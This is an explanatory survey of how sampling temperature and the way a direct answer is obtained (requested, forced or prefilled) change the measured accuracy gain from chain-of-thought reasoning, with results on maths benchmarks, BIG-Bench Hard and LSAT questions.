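# Reasoning before answering versus answering directly: accuracy on judgement tasks and the effect of sampling temperature

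## What is compared, and what temperature does to an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question directly or write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning takes time and costs money, but it raises accuracy on many tasks. The gain is harder to measure than it looks because it depends on how the evaluator obtains the direct answer. It can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each piece of text.

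### From prompts to reasoning models

Language models process text as word pieces (also called tokens), each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every word piece in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the model's input includes what it has already written, it can use a sum worked out in one sentence when writing the next.

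A trace, also called a chain of thought, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it. The reasoning gain is accuracy with a trace minus accuracy with a direct answer on the same questions, in percentage points.

Asking a model for a trace became a standard technique in 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked examples before each question, each with a question, a few sentences of working and an answer. In one example, the question was whether a pear would sink in water, and the working was that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so it would float. With eight such examples for arithmetic, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 57% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word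 problems, compared with 18% when the examples showed only answers. The gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical traces and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, the trace added very little or lowered accuracy.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then added a second prompt like "Therefore, the answer is" to collect the result. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, accuracy for a version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On CommonsenseQA, where the model picks one of several options, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. This was an early hint that gains on arithmetic might not carry over to picking an option.

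Developers have since built reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before the final answer without a prompt asking for it. The training is typically reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions to tasks with checkable answers. Many of these models let users turn the reasoning off or change its length with an effort setting, but the option to turn it off is disappearing from the strongest models. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, users cannot turn the reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, though they still can on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the top effort levels. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Sol has effort levels from "low" to "max", and neither it nor GPT-6 Astra supports "none".

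Developers are also losing control over temperature. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on its current models, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. Researchers who want to vary both the reasoning trace and the temperature therefore have to work mostly with open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves, or with older commercial ones.

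### Judgement tasks

In a judgement task, the model outputs a choice, a label or a score. Writing a proof or a computer program is not a judgement task, because the model has to construct the solution.

Wei and colleagues used questions about whether a sentence is plausible, such as "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship." Moutinho plays soccer and the NFC championship is an American football game, so the correct answer is "no".

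A second example comes from *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026). Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The task is to choose which event better explains this ending, Alec jumping up in front of everyone or Alec's phone ringing during a performance. The better explanation is the phone. Across 160 such items, 120 participants averaged 78.8% accuracy.

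The last is grading. A language model that does this is called a judge model. In one set-up from *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026), the judge model reads a question with two chatbots' replies and picks the better reply or declares a tie. The researchers count how often its verdict matches a reference label, which came from people for most of the questions.

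Judgement tasks suit the comparison because a direct answer can be a single token. They leave less room for improvement than arithmetic, because guessing scores about 50% on a two-option question and close to zero on an arithmetic problem with a free answer. Reasoning can add 40 points on arithmetic, but at most 30 on a two-option task where direct answers are already right 70% of the time.

### Two ways of drawing an answer

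Write x for the question, a for an answer and r for a trace. A direct answer is a draw from

p(a | x),

the probability the model gives to answer a right after reading the question. A reasoned answer is a draw from

P(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r).

The sum runs over every trace the model could write, weighting the probability of answer a given each trace by how likely the model is to write that trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write down both quantities in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* and point out that they differ. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because a trace may run to thousands of word pieces and the number of possible traces is far too large to enumerate. An evaluator can instead estimate the distribution by having the model write a trace and an answer many times, since each answer is one draw from P(a | x).

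Some invented numbers for the pear question show how direct and reasoned answers can differ in accuracy. Suppose that a model answering directly puts 40% on "no, it would not sink". Suppose also that 70% of its traces mention the density of a pear, after which it puts 95% on "no", and that the other 30% wander, after which it puts 30% on "no". The reasoned answer is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 75.5%. If instead only 10% of traces mention density, and the rest leave the model with 20% on "no", the probability falls to 27.5%, which is worse than answering directly. If no trace changes the answer probabilities, the two formulas give the same result.

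### Temperature

Temperature, written T, enters at the point where scores become probabilities. If zᵢ is the model's score for word piece i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

so that pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). At T = 1 these are the model's original probabilities. Values above 1 flatten them and values below 1 sharpen them. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring piece; always taking that piece is called greedy decoding, and people refer to it as temperature zero. An equivalent recipe is to raise each original probability to the power 1/T and rescale so that the total is one. Whatever the value of T, the order of the options stays the same, as Li and colleagues note for the case of a one-word verdict.

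Temperature can change accuracy when a model is unsure, although Li and colleagues infer that it mainly affects how much verdicts vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It gives the right answer a probability of 60% on 60 of the questions and 40% on the other 40. At T = 1 it gets 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 52 questions right on average. Under greedy decoding it always picks the more probable answer, so it gets all of the 60 right and all of the 40 wrong. Accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, even though the model has no more information than before.

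| Temperature | Probability on the favoured option | Direct accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 55.1% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 59.7% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 60.0% |

A reasoning gain measured only at T = 1 can therefore include 8 points that greedy decoding would have given without any reasoning. A majority vote over many direct answers would also recover nearly all of them. This gap shrinks as the model puts more probability on its favoured option. If it had put 95% there every time, accuracy at T = 1 would have been 59%, and greedy decoding would have added only one point. On a set of questions where the model favours the wrong option more often than the right one, greedy decoding lowers accuracy.

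Temperature affects only one draw when the answer is a single word piece, as assumed so far, but it affects every draw in a reasoning trace. If each draw at some temperature has a one in a thousand chance of producing a piece that makes the reasoning go wrong, the chance of at least one such piece in a trace of 500 is about 39%.

The risk isn't spread so evenly in real traces. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the model's uncertainty, or entropy, at each word piece in a set of traces. An even choice between two pieces has an entropy of about 0.69. Just over half of the pieces were below 0.01, which is close to certain, while only 20% were above 0.672. Moderate changes in temperature mostly affect that uncertain minority, where the trace could go one way or another.

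A low temperature also does not pick out the trace that is most probable as a whole, because it sharpens each choice separately, regardless of where that choice leads. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates this with a two-piece example in which one opening leads to very uncertain continuations. Halving the temperature leaves 30.8% of the probability on answers with that opening. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers and then rescaling, which accounts for the continuations, leaves 21.3%.

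Greedy decoding is the best setting for the direct answer in the example above, but it can be a poor one for the trace. Arthur reports that low temperatures raise the risk of loops, in which a reasoning model keeps repeating nearly the same passage, and that developers usually recommend settings between 0.6 and 1. An experiment may put the direct answer at a disadvantage if it runs both conditions at T = 1, or the trace if it runs both at T = 0. Running each condition at several temperatures is safer.

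### Four explanations of a reasoning gain

Suppose a model scores 10 points higher with a trace. At least four things could produce the difference, and several may contribute at once.

One is a faulty baseline, where the direct answers scored lower or higher than they should have because of how the evaluator collected them. Kojima and colleagues give an early example. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, their model scored 12.7% directly and 54.8% with a trace, an apparent gain of 42 points. They then replaced the closing prompt, which had been tailored to the answer format, with a plain "The answer is". Direct accuracy rose to 54.3% and accuracy with a trace fell to 52.3%, which eliminated the gain. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% score most likely means that many outputs contained no readable "yes" or "no".

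The comparison can instead understate the gain from reasoning when the supposedly direct answer also contains reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested a commercial model on competition mathematics. They measured a gain of 2.7 points when they only asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points when they forced one by starting the answer for the model and cutting it short.

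Sharpening, which the 100-question example illustrates, moves probability towards answers or traces the model already favoured, without adding new information. If every trace in that example endorsed the option the model already leaned towards, reasoning would score 60% at T = 1. That is 8 points more than a direct answer sampled at the same temperature, but no more than a greedy direct answer. Sharpening of this kind cannot explain the early arithmetic results, because Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues both used greedy decoding with and without the trace. PaLM's 39-point gain on GSM8K was therefore in addition to any gain from greedy decoding.

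A model does a fixed amount of computation for each word piece, so a long trace also gives it much more computation before it answers. Perhaps the extra computation is what helps, and the wording hardly matters. Wei and colleagues tested this by prompting models to write a row of dots before answering, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. This is weak evidence against the idea, because an equation is short and nobody had trained these models to use dots. Arthur cites later work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler worked in place of a trace on some tasks.

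When people say that a model reasoned its way to an answer, most mean that it took an inference step. This is a step in the trace that leads to a conclusion the direct answer did not favour, and whose content the final answer depends on. The density of the pear is an inference step if the model would otherwise have said that pears sink, and if a different density in the trace would have changed its answer. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), such steps should help when they break a difficult inference into easier ones, so that going from question to trace and then from trace to answer is easier than going directly from question to answer.

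When Wei and colleagues had models give the answer first and the reasoning after it, accuracy again stayed near the level of direct answers, so the reasoning has to come before the answer to help. They also read 50 traces from LaMDA, another Google model, that had ended in a correct answer, and found the logic sound in all but two. This is what we would expect if the model had worked through inference steps, but it doesn't prove that the answers depended on them, since a model could write a sound justification for an answer it was going to give anyway.

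Varying the temperature helps test whether reasoning only sharpens the direct answer. If a gain is as large at T = 0 as at T = 1, sharpening cannot explain it, because a greedy one-word answer is already as sharp as it can be. A gain that appears at T = 1 and vanishes at T = 0 would be strong evidence for sharpening, provided that the traces at T = 0 had not fallen into loops. Ariel and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with five models on competition mathematics, and the gains changed by less than a point between greedy decoding and T = 0.7. However, those answers are constructed solutions, and a model choosing between two options could gain much more from sharpening.

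A gain from reasoning that held at every temperature would still have several possible explanations. The request for a direct answer might be badly worded, which changing the temperature wouldn't fix. Extra computation and inference steps could each produce a stable gain, and telling them apart requires changing the content of the reasoning trace and checking whether the answer changes too. Sharpening could also still explain the gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling at a low temperature is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole sequences, so a model could be choosing better among lines of reasoning it already had, in a way that no temperature setting reproduces.

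## How a direct answer is obtained, and why the measured gain depends on it

Evaluators commonly get a direct answer from a model in one of two ways. For a requested answer, the evaluator adds an instruction like "Give only the final answer, without any working", which the model may not follow. For a forced answer, the evaluator writes the opening of the answer into the model's own reply, lets the model continue, and stops it a few tokens later. The same model can score very differently under the two methods, and the measured gain from reasoning then differs by the same amount.

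Most published work does not force the model to answer directly. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline and found that only four constrained the answer. In the other 16, the researchers asked for the final answer, showed examples that contained only answers (as Wei and colleagues did with PaLM), or posed the question with no instruction, so the model could still reason in writing.

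### One question, three conditions

To measure how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues ran 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model answered every question in three ways. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt included "Let's think step by step". In the requested condition, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the forced condition, the reply already began with the opening of an answer box, and the model could add at most 16 tokens. They turned off any built-in reasoning mode in all three conditions.

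The study used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates with varied wording and layout, because small changes in either can shift accuracy. The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of logic and language tasks) and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. BIG-Bench Hard is the closest to judgement tasks, since many of its questions are answered with the letter of an option.

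One MATH-500 question is about a student who wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what to multiply by instead. Asked for the final answer only, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 84 tokens, including the rule for dividing by a fraction, and correctly answered 3/2. When the answer box was already open, forcing it to answer immediately, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong. With the step-by-step prompt, it took 218 tokens and got 3/2 again. On this question, the step-by-step prompt therefore improved on the forced answer but not on the requested one.

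### How often models reason when asked not to

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. Averaged over models, 43% of requested answers were long on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, so a judge model read 2,525 of the requested answers. At most 1% of the short ones contained a step towards the answer that the question had not already stated. Among the long ones, 68% contained such a step on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the rest only added text, such as a restatement of the question. The share of long answers is therefore an upper bound on how often a model reasoned, but it is very easy to compute because it requires no answer key or judge.

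The wording of the request strongly affects how often models answer at length. On GSM8K, every model wrote at length on every question when the prompt did not mention showing working. When the prompt said not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Within each model whose share of long answers varied much between wordings, requested accuracy rose with that share. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings.

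Models were also more likely to answer at length on harder questions. This distorts the measured gain more than random lapses would, because the direct-answer baseline then includes reasoning on the questions where it is most likely to help.

### What this does to the gain

Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship, was the most accurate model they tested on both mathematics benchmarks. With its reasoning mode off, it answered 398 MATH-500 questions under eight templates. These answers produced the two gains mentioned earlier, 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. Someone who saw only the 2.7-point gain would conclude that this model hardly needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

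In fact it was reasoning most of the time. Of its requested answers, 79% were long, and every long answer from Qwen4-Max that the judge model read contained a reasoning step. A little algebra shows how far this accounts for the difference. Let C, R and F be accuracy with chain of thought, with requested answers and with forced answers, and let w be the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then

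R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max it is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 they measured. So the long answers explain most of the gap between 16.0 and 2.7.

The two assumptions are only roughly true. Across the 29 models on MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On those same questions, the models scored 46.9% with a chain of thought and only 17.7% when forced to answer directly. Unprompted reasoning seems to recover much, but not all, of the benefit of a full trace.

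Models differ in how much they reason unprompted, so the requested baseline shrinks the measured gain by different factors for different models, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Ariel and colleagues repeated the experiment on six larger models, and the GSM8K results for two of them show how the baseline can reverse which model appears to gain more.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
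| --- | --- | --- |
| Long requested answers | 41% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy, chain of thought | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy, requested | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy, forced | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Gain over requested | 39 points | 40 points |
| Gain over forced | 61 points | 41 points |

The two models seem to benefit about equally from reasoning when compared with requested answers, with Mistral slightly ahead, but Llama benefits far more when the comparison is with forced answers. Mistral's two baselines agree because it almost always gave a short answer when asked for one.

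Among the original 29 models, changing the baseline reversed which of two models gained more in about a fifth of all pairs (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Switching between two random prompt templates with the same baseline reversed only 4–8% of pairs. Some of the baseline reversals involve models with nearly equal gains, but 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also reversed. Ranking models by the corrected gain instead of the forced gain cut the number of pairs ordered differently from the requested ranking from 84 to 24 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

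Some general claims about reasoning also depend on the baseline, such as the claim that larger models gain more from chain of thought. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. A finding more relevant to judgement held under both baselines. Symbolic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard gained more than language tasks, by 14.5 points against requested answers and 18.2 against forced ones, so the smaller benefit on language tasks is probably not caused by how researchers collected the direct answers.

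All of these runs used greedy decoding. Ariel and colleagues also checked five models on MATH-500 at temperature 0.7. The share of long answers did not change, the gain over requested answers fell by 0.2 points, and the gain over forced answers fell by 0.7. The 95% intervals for all three changes include zero, and none extends beyond 2 points. Greedy decoding therefore does not explain the gap between the baselines, at least for mathematics. The check did not cover BIG-Bench Hard, and 0.7 is a fairly low temperature.

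### Where the correction fails

Ariel and colleagues held HotpotQA back until they had finished analysing the other benchmarks, and then tested their findings on it. The reversals persisted, at 21% of pairs. The correction didn't help, because many HotpotQA answers are long names, which can pass 16 tokens without any reasoning. Only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens did not fix this, because most of the answers that contained reasoning were shorter than that.

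The gain from chain of thought was also much smaller, with a median of 0.7 points over forced answers, so even small differences between the baselines could change how the models rank. Judgement tasks with small gains will probably have the same problem. If reasoning adds only a point or two, the wording of the request, the scoring rule and the choice of baseline can each affect the measured gain as much as the reasoning does.

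The measured gain can depend heavily on the scoring rule. The strict scorer in these experiments accepted only answers in the required box, while a more lenient one also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. On BIG-Bench Hard, forced accuracy for Ministral 3 8B, a small Mistral model, was 17.8% under strict scoring and 48.5% under lenient scoring, because the model often gave the right option in the wrong format. The gain from reasoning over forced answers was 59.6 points under strict scoring and 33.8 under lenient scoring, so about 26 points of the apparent benefit came from formatting.

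### Yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions

Mathematics makes up half of those benchmarks, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to tasks where the model only has to choose. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of answer, using two benchmarks for each: BoolQ and StrategyQA for yes/no questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro for multiple choice, and GSM8K and MATH for open answers. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

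The experiment used six modes. The first had built-in thinking on. The other five had it off, or at "minimal" for Gemini, which had no off setting in this experiment. One of these five added no further instruction, and another asked the model to think step by step. A third made a soft request for a direct answer, allowing a very short lead-in but no explanation. A fourth made a strict request: "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The last used prefilling, in which the model continued a reply that already began "The answer is" followed by the opening of a box. Only the three Qwen models and DeepSeek were run with prefilling.

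A judge model then checked whether the visible text before the answer contained an explicit inference step, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Five human annotators labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with the judge on 98.8% of them on average.

| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Explicit inference, six models** | | | |
| Thinking off | 5.2% | 45.6% | 99.7% |
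| Strict request | 0.1% | 5.4% | 62.0% |
| **Accuracy, four models** | | | |
| Thinking off | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Strict request | 83.9% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Prefilled | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

The effect of turning thinking off therefore depends heavily on the task. On yes/no questions, most models answered directly. On open questions, they moved their reasoning into the ordinary reply nearly every time. Multiple-choice questions were in between, and the models differed a lot on them.

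Other ways of switching reasoning off have a similar problem. In the NoThinking method, the evaluator inserts a finished reasoning section. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) found in *The Zero-Step Thinking* that a 32-billion-parameter model still wrote 1,280 tokens per GSM8K question with this method, compared with 1,453 when it reasoned normally. Putting the answer prefix in the user's message instead of the model's reply doesn't work either. When Lei and colleagues tried it, the models behaved much as they did with thinking off and no further instruction.

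Strict requests produced direct answers more often, but compliance varied so much between models that the resulting accuracies are hard to compare. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B fell from 93.4% with thinking off to 44.4% under the strict request, where 93% of its replies contained only an answer. The much smaller Qwen3-4B stayed at 90.0%, but none of its replies contained only an answer, because it still worked through the problems. Its higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is better than the larger model at answering arithmetic problems directly.

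Differences in how often models follow the request to answer directly can also reverse their ranking on a judgement task. MMLU includes 895 "moral scenarios" questions, which ask whether each of two described acts is clearly wrong. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B never gave a bare answer to these questions, while Qwen3-32B always did. Under the strict request, both models always gave a bare answer.

| Moral scenarios | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
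| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, thinking on | 61.2% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy, thinking off | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, strict request | 36.5% | 58.2% |
| Gain over thinking off | 5.6 points | 14.2 points |
| Gain over strict request | 24.7 points | 14.8 points |

The larger model gains more from reasoning if the baseline is "thinking off", but the smaller one gains more if the baseline is an answer with no visible reasoning. The second comparison seems to be the better measure of what reasoning contributes, because the first compares two kinds of reasoning for Qwen3-4B.

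The gain is easier to interpret on StrategyQA, where turning thinking on raised the accuracy of the three Qwen models by 7 to 10 points over thinking off and by 6 to 9 points over the strict request. Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to every question in both baselines and still gained about 10 points with thinking on. These runs were at temperature zero, so random sampling that hurt the direct answers can't easily explain the gain. On BoolQ, where the model reads a passage that should contain the answer, thinking changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction.

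Seeing the options makes it easier for a model to give a bare answer, but it may still need to do the calculation to answer correctly. Lei and colleagues rewrote numeric-answer questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro as yes/no questions ("Proposed answer: 50. Is it correct?") and as open questions. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B used explicit inference on 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 37% of the yes/no versions. The strict request lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 52.9% on the multiple-choice versions and from 78.9% to 69.6% on the yes/no versions.

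### What forcing does to an answer

Forcing a direct answer seems to solve the problem of models reasoning when told not to, but it can change more than the amount of reasoning. In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, prefilling lowered accuracy on yes/no questions by 9.2 points, even though there was almost no visible reasoning left to remove. The strict request had already removed what little there was without lowering accuracy.

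Nearly all of the real loss came from DeepSeek, whose accuracy on yes/no questions fell from roughly 83% to 56%. On about 28% of these questions, its first box was empty, unclosed or otherwise unreadable, and Lei and colleagues counted such answers as wrong. In one case, the model closed the box without writing anything in it and gave its answer afterwards: "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state, not a territory".

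The three Qwen models each lost less than half a point when the mix of questions was the same in both conditions. The published averages overstate their loss because the two smaller models answered the full benchmarks with thinking off but only a sample with prefilling, and the sample contained a larger share of the harder StrategyQA questions. So the 9-point figure is good evidence that a forced answer can understate a model's ability, but the main reason is that some forced answers were unreadable, which an evaluator would catch by checking how many are readable.

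Even with prefilling, the evaluator needs to cut the reply short, or at least score only the first answer. Lei and colleagues let the models keep writing and scored the first boxed answer. On a question about whether a giant crab could stretch out fully on a king-size mattress, the largest Qwen model first answered yes, then compared the crab's leg span with the mattress and changed its answer to no. Scoring the last answer would have credited the direct condition with an answer reached by reasoning. The box can also contain reasoning, as when the same model filled it with the sum 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160. A 16-token cap leaves room for a calculation this short, but not for much more.

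On multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models scored 8 to 10 points lower with prefilling than with thinking off, again after matching the mix of questions. Here there was visible reasoning to remove. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy was about 69% with a strict request and 68% with prefilling, which agrees with the assumption behind the corrected gain that short requested answers score about the same as forced ones.

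Forcing a direct answer sometimes gives higher accuracy than asking for one. Ariel and colleagues found that, under lenient scoring, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for the answer and 50.7% when they opened the answer box for it. When asked, it answered at length only 4% of the time. It is unclear why the opened box helped, but the result means that forcing an answer does more than remove the reasoning from a requested one.

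The trace condition can fail too. Ariel and colleagues also ran eight models with their built-in reasoning mode on, capping each reply at 30,720 tokens. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B hit the cap on 42% of GSM8K questions and scored 55.3%, compared with 96.3% when it reasoned in its ordinary reply. These runs used greedy decoding, so many of the unfinished traces may have been the kind of loop Arthur describes. Anyone who saw only the 55.3% score would greatly underestimate how much reasoning helps that model.

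### Which baseline to use

Requested answers, in the exact wording the product will use, are the right comparison for someone deciding whether to pay for reasoning in a product. If the model reasons a little when asked not to, users benefit from that. Ariel and colleagues estimated the effect of using the wrong baseline for a team that can afford chain of thought for only a third of its models. Suppose the team picks the models with the largest gains over forced answers, but the remaining models will be asked for the final answer. On MATH-500, the models chosen this way gain 13 points less on average than models chosen by their gains over requested answers. If the team doesn't know how it will deploy the models, it can split its trial between the two baselines.

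A baseline for measuring what written reasoning contributes should contain none, which favours forced answers. Forced answers need a lenient scorer and a count of unreadable replies. When the options are fixed, as in most judgement tasks, the evaluator can also restrict the model to producing one of them. Ariel and colleagues did this on BIG-Bench Hard, which made every answer readable, but 21% of model pairs still changed order between this baseline and the one that only requested a direct answer. Restricting the output is also the closest practical match to p(a | x), the probability of an answer right after the question. A strict request for a direct answer is a reasonable substitute on yes/no questions, where models mostly comply. With either method, evaluators should report the share of long answers next to the gain.

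Direct answers are harder to get from the newest flagship models because some no longer let users turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic, the effort setting on Claude Fable 5.2 controls only how deeply the model thinks.

When a model can always reason before answering, its one-word reply to "give only the final answer" may follow a long trace that the user never sees, so evaluators can't tell from the length of the visible reply whether the model reasoned. To force a direct answer, they need an interface that supports prefilling, which lets them write the start of the model's reply. Lei and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash out of their prefilling test because they could not confirm that either model had such an interface. Evaluators can still compare low effort with high effort on such models, but that measures the value of extra reasoning, which may be small even when the first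 few sentences of a trace matter a great deal.

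## Questions with a correct answer: law-school, science and theory-of-mind tests

By 2024, researchers had repeatedly measured how much reasoning before answering improves accuracy on questions with an agreed correct answer. The results suggested that written reasoning helped a lot with mathematics and logic but very little with most other questions. Results from newer models are less consistent.

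### The picture in 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

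They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, using greedy decoding. They checked that the direct answers came early in the replies, which makes it less likely that the models reasoned first without being prompted to.

| Average over 14 models | Direct | With a trace | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 points |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 points |
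| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 points |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 points |
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 points |

"Soft reasoning" covers tasks like reading comprehension and murder mysteries, where the model must combine facts stated in ordinary language. On knowledge questions, the gain from reasoning first came mostly from calculation. Up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. In the published papers, MMLU's moral-scenarios questions were an exception, showing a large gain although they involve no mathematics. Sprague and colleagues attribute this to the format, which requires the model to answer two separate questions and then combine the answers.

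To find out why traces help with calculation, they had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The model then stated the answer at once, worked through the plan in writing, or had a program execute it. Having a plan did not account for most of the gain. Models did much better when they worked through the plan in writing, and in most settings better still when a program executed it. A trace therefore seems to help mainly as a place to carry out a calculation. A commonsense question, such as where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water, involves no calculation.

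Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the strongest models, each gained 8.1 points on soft reasoning, four times the average. On one set of puzzles about allocating people to teams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 63.2% to 80.4%, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 fell from 66.8% to 58.0%. So even in 2024, the small gains on language tasks may have depended as much on how well the models reasoned as on the tasks.

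Reasoning can also lower accuracy substantially. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, first released in 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on six kinds of task from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. Models did clearly worse with chain of thought on three of them, and the effects on the other three were mixed. The largest drop, 36.3 points, comes from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with GPT-4o. Because these are different models, the reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

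### The LSAT with thinking on and off

The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, allows a comparison of newer models with those of 2024. Its logical reasoning and reading comprehension questions each have five options. On reading comprehension, the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested averaged 73.5% when they answered directly and 73.2% when they reasoned first.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, two of which had a setting for turning thinking off. In one logical reasoning question, a researcher disputes that Massachusetts, in 1690, was the first government outside China to issue paper currency, because New France paid soldiers with playing cards in 1685. The task is to find the assumption that completes the argument, which is that the cards were made of paper.

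Ku used two sets of questions. The smaller has 77 questions from the April 2025 test, which came out after the training cutoffs of all eight models. The larger has 1,037 questions from ten older tests, which the models may have seen in training.

| | Thinking on | Thinking off | Right only with thinking on | Right only with thinking off | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **77 questions** | | | | | |
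| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| **633 older logical reasoning questions** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 26 | 2 | <0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 94.0% | 28 | 3 | <0.001 |
| **404 older reading questions** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.8% | 97.5% | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. It uses only the questions that exactly one mode got right. Let b be the number that only the first mode got right, and c the number that only the second got right. If the two modes were equally accurate, each of these b + c questions would be equally likely to favour either mode. For Claude Opus 4 on the 77 questions, b is 6 and c is 0. The probability that all six would favour the same mode by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or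 about 0.031. For GPT-5's 4 to 0 split, the probability is 0.125, which is weak evidence by itself. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, where N is the total number of questions, so Claude Opus 4 gained 6/77, or 7.8 percentage points.

Neither model missed any of the 77 questions with thinking on that it got right with thinking off. On the larger set, this happened 3 times for GPT-5 and 7 times for Claude Opus 4. At those rates we would expect less than one such case in 77 questions, so the zeros are not surprising.

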